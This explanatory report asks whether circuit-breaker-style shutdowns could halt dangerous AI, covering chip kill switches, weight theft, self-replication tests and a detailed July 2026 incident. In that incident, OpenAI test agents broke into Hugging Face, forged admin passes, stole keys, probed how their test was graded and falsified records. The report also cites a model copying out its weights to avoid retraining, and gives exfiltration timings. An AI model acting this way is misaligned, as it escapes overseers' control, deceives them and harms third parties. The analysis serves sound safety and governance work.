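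Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and lists other machines that use its chips, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Lawmakers could exclude many of these machines by covering only the largest data-centre chips, although hospitals and governments rent those too. The risk of theft is harder to avoid, because whoever stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. An attacker who blocked renewals could also shut down chips around the world. Foreign buyers would have to trust the government that controlled the key.

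Some critics think the Chip Security Act could lead to such a switch despite its clause against requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Senate version would require officials to study ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work.

Slowing a chip down would do less harm than stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted its cache, the fast memory that holds data the chip uses often. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed a language model's reading of its prompt by up to 80 per cent but hardly affected how fast it wrote its answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond. A regulator could use throttling to gain time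 before a full stop, much as exchanges use price bands. This would require new chips, and something else would have to detect the danger and send the signal.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these controls in a "Compute Pause Button", meant to stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations, a figure regulators already use, as a possible first limit. An international body would set the limit, and a registry would record who held advanced chips. Cloud providers would check their customers' identities, and governments would control exports and production. The chips themselves would enforce the limit in the ways shown below.

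| Mechanism | What it does | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on operations | Stops a chip after a set amount of calculation | Several years | Developers can split a training run into smaller ones |
| Offline licence | Gives a chip a renewable budget of calculations | Under a year on existing chips | Owners may tamper with the chip's software or forge licences |
| Limits on links between chips | Keeps groups of chips too small for large training runs | Under a year | New training methods need less communication |
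| Model locking | Encrypts weights so that they run only on approved chips | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse the model |

The estimate for licences is much shorter than Ansari's because it is based on updating firmware, the basic software inside a chip. Existing chips could receive the update, but a skilled owner could probably remove it.

The cap on operations is the hardware proposal most like a stock market circuit breaker, because it has a numerical threshold and the chip stops automatically. But unlike a fall in the S&P 500, the number of operations is only an indirect sign of danger, because it suggests how capable a model might be.

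The right threshold also falls as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations now might take between a third and a sixtieth of that in a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would bring more and smaller groups of chips under the rules.

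Koopmanschap returned to this problem in *How to Catch a GPU*. He and Barten think inspectors could control known sites even with a low limit, because they could always turn off the power. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s, and an owner who tried hard to conceal a site might hide even more than that.

### Why running a model is harder to stop than training one

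The Compute Pause Button acts on training, but in an emergency the model may already exist, and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the whole model with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte, so the example is realistic.

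Older chips can also run the model. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need two servers. Its owner could also fit it into one by compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

Training the same model on one eight-chip server would take about 100 years, assuming that training requires 10²⁵ operations and each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would finish in 29 days, but they would draw 10 megawatts and probably show up on satellite images. The server draws roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

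Closing large sites would still limit what a trained model could do, because one server can't answer millions of users or run thousands of agents at full speed. But a single server might be enough to attack one company, and no satellite would find it. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be far easier than containing one afterwards, because containment would require monitoring even small groups of chips.

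### Emergency measures from 2025

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) deals mainly with planned halts, but an appendix lists measures for an emergency. Responders would first find the machines running the AI system, perhaps from their internet addresses. If the system had reached only a few data centres, they could switch those off. Finding it could be impossible if it had spread to home computers.

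Other measures would make it harder for an AI system to spread. Cloud providers, financial services and freelance work websites could check that new customers were real people, so that the system could not easily rent machines or hire people to help it. Governments could also look for weaknesses in computer networks beforehand and ask the public not to cooperate with the system. As a last resort, the list includes research into electromagnetic weapons, cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether any of these would work against a system that had spread widely.

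The list also includes circuit breakers on things that AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. These work without anyone having to find the hardware the AI runs on. A stock market halt stops an AI agent's trades whether the agent runs in a Google data centre or a garage, because the trades still have to reach an exchange. Most of the other things an AI agent can do online, such as breaking into a company's network, don't pass through a central point like an exchange.

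Barnett and colleagues also rated how ready each measure was. They judged that inspections and controls at data centres needed no new technology, while location checks and usage limits built into chips lacked working prototypes. Nvidia's software has since made the low rating for location checks look out of date, but hardware that can enforce licences against a determined owner is still years away.

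### What lies beyond the large sites

Control of large data centres would cover the training of the most advanced models and the main hosted services. It would also cover agents on rented machines, if somebody could identify the right account. Five American companies own most of this hardware, so the US government could reach much of it through them.

Private servers are much harder to reach. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after a thorough search of the records, around a million advanced chips might still have no known owner, enough for 125,000 servers of eight chips each. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead. This would make future chips easier to control, but it would disadvantage people who have good reasons to keep their data on their own machines.

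Requiring new AI chips to have a licence to run would not affect those already sold. If the world's stock grew tenfold and every new chip needed a licence, the old ones would make up only a tenth of the total. But the 20 million or so in use today would still work without permission until they wore out or their owners replaced them.

An American order could apply to data centres that American companies own abroad, though the local government might object. It would have much less force at foreign-owned sites. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China would be enough to train large models as well as run them, and C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and traders in South-East Asia. Only the Chinese government could order a halt at Chinese sites. It has shown little support for American control of chips, and in July it denounced proposed American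 measures on chip exports as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

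## Models that have already been copied

Closing a provider's service or a known data centre does not affect copies of the model on other people's machines. Stock markets do not have this problem, because a trade exists only in the records of the venue where it took place and of the clearing house, which settles trades between buyers and sellers. Whoever controls those records can block a trade or undo it, as happened after the flash crash.

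A model's weights are a file, and other copies of it still work after the developer deletes its own. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted everything, because training a large model puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, and points out that a developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outside thief could steal one.

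A copy of a model can end up outside its developer's control because someone steals it, the developer publishes it, or the model copies itself. A pause by the original provider has a different effect in each case.

### Stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. By 2024, however, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A leak doesn't require a break-in, since someone with permission to use the file can pass it on.

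There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights in 2026. On 1 October the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported that the US congressman Ro Khanna had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to obtain their weights. The article, *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), describes outright theft of complete weights as still fairly rare, but gives no example.

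Companies might not disclose the theft of a model. In July the Californian broadcaster KQED noted that no mandatory disclosure rule covered AI containment failures, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported any. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

If a thief had a copy, a pause would cut off everyone who used the model through its provider but leave the thief's copy running, and the provider could not monitor it. Separate safeguards, such as the classifiers around Fable 5, would not come with the weights. Other safeguards are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip them out and distribute the unrestricted model widely. When defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, a thief who had already stolen it would have kept access.

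A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without taking the file. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies said six companies based in China had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A pause interrupts distillation by cutting off the supply of answers from the provider, but it does not affect a rival model that has already learned from them.

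### How long a theft takes

Suppose a thief wants to send out a file of one terabyte, about the size of the leading open-weight models. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. At ten gigabits per second it takes 13 minutes.

Companies usually take far longer to notice an intruder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of ten days, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. A one-gigabit connection could transfer the whole file 108 times in that period. The median covers businesses in general, and a leading AI developer may watch its weights more closely.

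The events of July suggest that even leading developers can be slow to notify those affected. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI took that long to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's newer rule allows up to an hour between detecting worrying behaviour and pausing. A one-gigabit connection carries 450 gigabytes in an hour, so a cut-off at that point would leave the thief with less than half the file. At ten gigabits, the thief would already have had the whole file for more than 45 minutes.

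Compression shortens the transfer further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who try to smuggle weights out of a data centre. Even halving the file would cut the one-gigabit transfer to 67 minutes, barely longer than OpenAI's hour.

### Keeping the file inside

A developer can make theft much slower by limiting how much data leaves its servers. This is practical because model weights are far larger than written answers. Stretching the one-terabyte transfer to ten days would require a limit of about 9.3 megabits per second. At four bytes per token, that still allows about 290,000 tokens per second, enough for nearly 6,000 users receiving 50 tokens a second each. A provider with millions of users would need a higher limit, and a thief who used all of it would finish sooner.

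The limit could also cut the connection automatically when outgoing data passed a threshold. It would then resemble a circuit breaker, but it would be a preventive measure, because cutting the connection doesn't affect a complete copy that has already left. An exchange, by contrast, can halt trading in the middle of a crash and still do some good, because the next sale also has to pass through it.

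Network limits do not stop an employee from leaving with a model's weights on a portable drive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for leading AI laboratories, also lists threats from compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. *AI Security Priorities* recommends hardware that protects the weights even if the surrounding software fails. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that securing weights would take significant further effort, but that there was no technical obstacle to limiting open release.

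### Published weights

A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so pausing its hosted version does not stop the copies people have already downloaded. Barnett thinks the authorities might still contain a model that its developer had shared with only a few people, although they could hardly check that nobody had passed it on. Barnett considers the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

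Copies of published models could keep running during a halt, so its effect depends partly on how good the best of them are. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks. They performed about as well as closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Halting a closed model might therefore gain about half a year before open-weight models match it.

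Defenders benefit from published weights too. James reports that after the July break-in, Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

A language model normally cannot read its own weights. But as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, an agent with access to a computer's files could make a perfect copy of the file that holds its weights and start a new instance of itself. Surviving elsewhere is harder, because the agent also has to obtain a suitable computer, set up the software that runs the model, and keep its access to that computer.

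Early tests examined these steps separately. The AI Security Institute gave models tasks such as opening a cloud account, passing an identity check and moving weights to another server past security measures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares results on 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

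*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, bases its conclusion about replication on two studies from 2025. It finds that one gave weak evidence that models could replicate, and the other, which introduced the institute's tasks, gave weak evidence against it. Neither showed a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles without human help. Tests from 2026 have since combined more of the steps.

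Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT installed a Qwen model instead, because their own files are not publicly available (Euronews, *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused.

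| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 | 56 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 86 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 97 | 81 |

Most of the failures came after the break-in. Three of the Qwen models often took over the server but then failed to find or transfer the file. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred it but could not get the copy to respond. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33 per cent of attempts. The success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for the version released nine months later. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

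Refusals were common but inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 attempts and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse.

The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next machine unaided. In a separate series of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 per cent for the second server in the chain and 6 per cent for the third.

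The test conditions were easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no intrusion detection, login details the agent could reach and chips powerful enough to run the model. The researchers told the agent which server to attack. They did not test whether it could find such servers on the real internet, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Outside experts thought it was too soon to panic, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

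*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes a second, longer test. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and had an open-weight model choose its attacks. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it spread to 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

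Only some of those 20 machines held a copy of the weights. Machines without suitable chips sent their requests to infected machines with such chips, so cutting off the latter would have disabled many of the rest. The researchers had put common weaknesses on the machines, which helped the worm, but they had also left out features that would have hidden it. Because the model ran on stolen hardware, no AI company could have stopped the worm by closing an account.

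In both tests, people told the software to spread. The AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the time of its 2025 report, but models have tried in staged situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a comparison group.

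If a hosted model did copy itself off the provider's servers, a pause would stop the original and any agents still running there, but not the escaped copy. The Palisade tests show that a pause could be incomplete even when the hosted model doesn't copy its own weights. Suspending Claude would have ended the break-ins it was carrying out, but the Qwen copies it had already started would have kept running.

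### The window after an escape

Responders can still stop an escaped copy early on. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up backups elsewhere. During this period, it still depends on particular machines and connections, which responders can identify and cut off.

A copied model needs electricity, a network connection and at least one server with enough memory. To get more machines, it must pay for them or break into them. At each step, a cloud company, bank or network operator has a chance to notice and refuse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting escaped AI from public information, says that a system in the early stages of seeking power may leave obvious traces, but that a more capable one may learn to leave fewer and to make its activity look legitimate.

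The traces of a copied model include large file transfers, sudden heavy use of chips and scans of other computers. But AI companies move large models between servers every day, so a transfer alone proves little. The agents in the Palisade tests also moved the file in several ways, so a monitor looking for only one would have missed the others.

A person who steals a model also needs hardware to run it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. That removes one motive for theft, but it does not deter a thief who wants the model for a few cyberattacks. A copy used this way is also harder to find than one sold to the public, because it has no customers.

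Gruetzemacher does not say how long the window lasts. In the Palisade tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes on servers with no defences, and real targets would probably take longer. But even at one new machine a day, a system would have spread to ten machines by the time a typical company noticed the intrusion.

Pausing the original service can prevent more copies from leaving, and the provider's records may show where the first copy went. The owners of the machines it reached then have to shut that copy down. If they act too late, the result could be the scenario Gruetzemacher describes, in which a swarm of copies spreads across cloud services and home devices. Each copy might be fairly weak, but responders would have to remove copies faster than they replicated.

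## Attacks already under way when the service stops

When a provider switches off a hosted model, the model stops acting, but the effects of what it has already done remain. This matters most if the model was attacking somebody else's computers. An attacker usually leaves a foothold, which is access that lasts after the attacker stops, such as a stolen password or an installed program. A seller who drives down a share price leaves nothing like this on the exchange, so a trading halt stops the selling completely.

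The best-documented example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Different people interrupted the agents at different points, sometimes without knowing what they were interrupting, and the records show what continued each time.

### Five interruptions

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

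OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. According to its technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June to a scan of machines inside the company's research network. Responders traced the scan to the cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

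A circuit breaker tied to that alert would have stopped the agents two weeks before they got into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. But it might only have delayed them, because agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves on the package server the day before the alert, and a pause would not have deleted those accounts.

The first real interruption came on 5 July, when OpenAI took the overloaded server offline to rebuild it. This was more thorough than a market halt because staff also looked for footholds and removed those they found. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents reached the internet again by a route nobody had closed.

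The research model itself may be part of the explanation, because rebuilding a server does not change what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained this model during the weeks when the old message board and the unintended internet access were available, and some of that training rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

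At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR could not find out why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. This is the closest event on record to a test of switching agents off during an attack.

The attack slowed but did not end. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily counts of recovered actions, which work out to about 320 an hour on 11 July, 160 on 12 July, and 80 on 13 July until the log ends that afternoon. The mass stop probably explains only part of the slowdown, because the agents were also failing to find what they were looking for.

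Some of the most serious intrusions came after the coordinators had stopped, when the remaining agents used stolen keys that still worked. On the evening of 11 July, agents found one key to Hugging Face's private company network and another to its code repositories. The remaining agents used the first to join the network late on 12 July and the second to alter a private repository on 13 July.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible, and the tests continued. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created another administrator account. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the test from running.

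Switching off the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used models in the research model's family. But OpenAI says it ended all training and inference for the main research model on 25 July, and it shut down another version, which was little used, on 29 July. The company needed ten days to find and stop every version it now knows of, even on systems it controlled.

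| Date | What stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The package server and the cybersecurity tests | The models' learned habits and other flaws in the server |
| 12 July | Many of the attacking agents | The other agents and the stolen keys |
| 13 July | Access to Hugging Face's systems | The tests at OpenAI and copies of data on public websites |
| 19–20 July | The cybersecurity test | Other work by the research model's family |
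| 23–29 July | The research model's family | Public links containing stolen keys that no longer worked |

### What depended on OpenAI's servers

The agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had stopped all inference for both models on 11 July, the agents could not have chosen another target, written another program or interpreted another result. Nobody tried this, but it is a fairly safe conclusion from how the models work.

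Losing the ability to adapt would have hurt the attack badly. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents made progress by trying something else. A fixed program could have repeated an action that worked, but it could not have adapted in this way.

However, the agents may not have depended entirely on OpenAI's models. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September and based on traces left on public websites, found that the agents had also tried to query other language models through Hugging Face. If a planted program could get its next instructions from one of those models, it could keep adapting after OpenAI had switched off its own models.

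### Stolen keys and planted programs

A stolen password works until it expires or somebody revokes it, whether or not the thief is still active. On 9 July, agents obtained one-year access passes to OpenAI's package server. If OpenAI had paused the agents and done nothing else, those passes could have worked until July 2027.

On 13 July the agents stole the key that the server used to sign its administrator passes. The server accepted any pass with a valid signature, so anyone with the key could forge passes. Cancelling a forged pass would achieve little unless OpenAI also replaced the key.

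Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen key. The earlier agents had left it, along with code for forging passes, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. The new agents forged an administrator pass, which the server accepted. Their model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but its later training was different. Like the research model, it was not meant for release.

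An order to stop one named model would not have prevented this. If OpenAI had shut down the research model on 13 July and changed nothing else, the key would presumably still have worked on 19 July. Only OpenAI has described the episode in detail. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July and excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The agents also left programs running. One program on Hugging Face's machines checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, carried them out and uploaded the results. When it started on a machine, it sent back temporary passwords without needing a command.

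If OpenAI had stopped every agent, that program would probably have kept checking and found nothing new. It would still have been dangerous, because anyone able to edit the dataset could have sent it a command. Hugging Face had to remove the program or rebuild the machine to be safe.

Software planted by an agent can keep working after the agent has stopped. METR describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to learn how OpenAI's software marked their work. An agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, but its trip-wire then activated and sent information about the marking to the message board.

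In another case, an agent replaced a trusted software package on OpenAI's server with a doctored version. Any machine that later requested the package could have installed and run the agent's code, even after all the agents had stopped. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Removing all this was a separate job from stopping the test. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of programs started by the models, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding the affected group of machines, along with its database and storage.

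Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. The company also advised its users to replace their own access keys. A provider's kill switch cannot do any of this, because the work has to be done on the victims' computers and accounts.

### Material on other people's websites

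The agents left data and tools on services unrelated to the test. OpenAI (2026) found that during the attack the agents used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data. They also used public websites without breaking into them, including ones for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages.

The largest known collection was on a link-shortening service, which normally turns a long web address into a short one. The agents created almost a million links, each containing a piece of data and the address of the next link. The Swarm traces researchers followed these chains and recovered more than 80,000 programs and other items, some of which contained Hugging Face keys.

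These links stayed online for more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this set of links until the researchers reported it on 21 September. It said the contents matched material from its own investigation and that it had revoked the exposed keys in July.

Revoking passwords and keys works better than trying to delete every copy. Hugging Face did not have to find all the links, because replacing a key made every copy of it useless. Copied files, such as private documents, remain readable even after their owner changes every password.

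### Finding the right switch

A government or a victim can ask a provider to stop a model only if they know which provider to ask. On 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face still did not know what model they were using. It thought the model could be a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one with no restrictions, in which case there might have been no provider to call.

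OpenAI discovered the connection four days later. While investigating the attack on its own systems, it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because attackers had used them in the break-in. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week before anyone knew whose off switch to use.

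OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, but METR found that the agents had already become much less active after the mass stop on 12 July. Both probably helped end the attack, since the mass stop left fewer attackers and Hugging Face then removed the access the rest were still using.

When the remaining agents lost access, one received an error message that usually means a service is unavailable, guessed that the system was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. If Hugging Face had automatically restored access after 15 minutes, as exchanges resume trading after a halt, this agent might have continued.

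The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked. Many of them could already calculate the secret codes that counted as answers, but expected the marking software to reject a code obtained by cheating.

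OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. If Hugging Face's reading is right, the attack might have ended by itself once the agents found the solutions. That is less likely if METR is right that the agents were looking for a way past a check that did not exist. Responders therefore should not count on an AI system to stop once it reaches what they assume is its goal.

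Hugging Face's and OpenAI's estimates of the damage differ less than they seem to. Hugging Face found that the agents had read only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI's technical report has a longer list because it also covers Hugging Face's own code, passwords and internal services.

The investigators may not have found everything. METR estimates that it saw a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board in the week it studied. About 7 per cent of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, though the falsifications METR saw were only small and obvious experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators, the agents also had administrator access to machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted messages but cannot rule it out.

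The records were too long for people to read in full, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. Such uncertainty is a good reason to rebuild compromised machines instead of removing only the footholds that investigators find.

### Malicious software with and without its own model

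Attackers can also use AI to write malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a recent case, summarising research by JFrog, which makes the package server software used at OpenAI. On 24 November 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.4 published what looked like a small language model on Hugging Face. The files contained no model weights, but they did contain a program that stole passwords and keys.

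Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published secrets stored there, including the key the agent used to reach its model. The same account published another version five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

If OpenAI had closed the operator's account after the first upload, the agent could not have used GPT-5.4 to produce the second version, though the operator might have switched to another model. The first version would have stayed online and could still have stolen passwords, because the finished program did not contain a model. Hugging Face could have stopped new downloads by removing it, but anyone who had already downloaded it would have had to delete their own copy.

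Malware can depend more heavily on a hosted model if it gets instructions from the model while it runs. For example, it might send the model a description of the infected computer and get back a command suited to that computer. When the provider closes the account, the malware stops receiving these commands. It can still run its built-in code, and an attacker could prepare for a cut-off by setting up the malware with accounts at several providers.

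Malware that carries an open-weight model, or installs one on the machines it infects, does not need a provider. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that ran its model on infected machines with suitable chips. To stop such an attack, defenders would have to disconnect the machines running the model or remove it from them. The need for suitable chips limits where such malware can run its model. A smaller model could run on more machines but would be less capable.

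| How the malware uses a model | What closing the provider's account stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model wrote it beforehand | Help with new versions | The finished program |
| It consults a hosted model while running | New instructions from that model | Its built-in functions and any access already gained |
| It carries its own model | Nothing | The whole attack |

An attacker can combine all three. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reasoned with models on OpenAI's servers but left behind ordinary programs that could run without those models. Defenders who see only the activity on their own machines may be unable to tell which kind of attack they face, as Hugging Face found in July. They therefore need a way to block the attack themselves, even if a provider might also be able to stop it.

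### Harm that no shutdown can undo

Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo the publication of a file. During the July attack, agents copied private data from Hugging Face to public pages. Hugging Face can delete those pages, and OpenAI can delete the copies on its own servers, but neither can retrieve a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

Encryption protected some of this material. One agent encrypted a private archive of test material and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset. But Swarm traces found that the keys to some of the agents' other encrypted files were in separate chains of public links.

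Deleted data can also be impossible to recover without a backup. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. If the commands had actually deleted data, switching off the agents afterwards would not have restored it.

Other harm depends on what people do before they learn that an AI system has misled them. On 13 July an agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a misleading description that made the change look harmless. The proposal triggered an automatic check that ran some of the agent's code, but nobody adopted the change. If an employee had approved it, Hugging Face might have installed the agent's code in its own product, and shutting down the agent would not have removed that code.

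The same is true outside computer systems. If an agent sends a false invoice and a clerk pays it, stopping the agent does not bring the money back, although the bank may be able to recover it by acting quickly. If an agent enters the wrong dose in a hospital record and a nurse gives that dose to a patient, the patient needs treatment whether or not the agent is still running.

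## Whether waiting makes things better

A stock exchange reopens 15 minutes after a Level 1 halt without having repaired anything. That makes sense if prices fell because buyers were briefly missing, since more may arrive during the wait. A hacked computer gets no safer in 15 minutes unless somebody works on it.

### Why prices sometimes recover

A share can trade well below what most investors think it is worth because few of them are ready to buy at that moment. A buyer has to notice the drop, check whether bad news explains it and find the money. The few who can act at once demand a discount from a seller in a hurry. As more buyers arrive, they compete and the price rises.

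*Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital* (Duffie, 2010) illustrates this with companies removed from the S&P 500. Funds that copy the index have to sell such a company's shares at about the time it leaves, almost regardless of price. On average, the shares lost about 8 per cent when the removal was announced and another 6 per cent before it took effect, but they had recovered the loss sixty days later.

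Markets recover at very different speeds. On a busy electronic exchange, new buyers may reverse most of the effect of a large sale within seconds. After a major hurricane, insurers have less money to back new policies, so the price of disaster insurance jumps and may take many months to come down. A 15-minute pause could help in the first market but not in the second.

A halt can also improve the information that traders act on. A trader who orders a sale at the best available price does not know what that price will be, while one who sets a price in advance cannot account for later events. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) shows mathematically how this uncertainty can turn a surge of orders into a crash, and concludes that a well-designed circuit breaker may help the market absorb the surge.

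### Missing buyers or bad news

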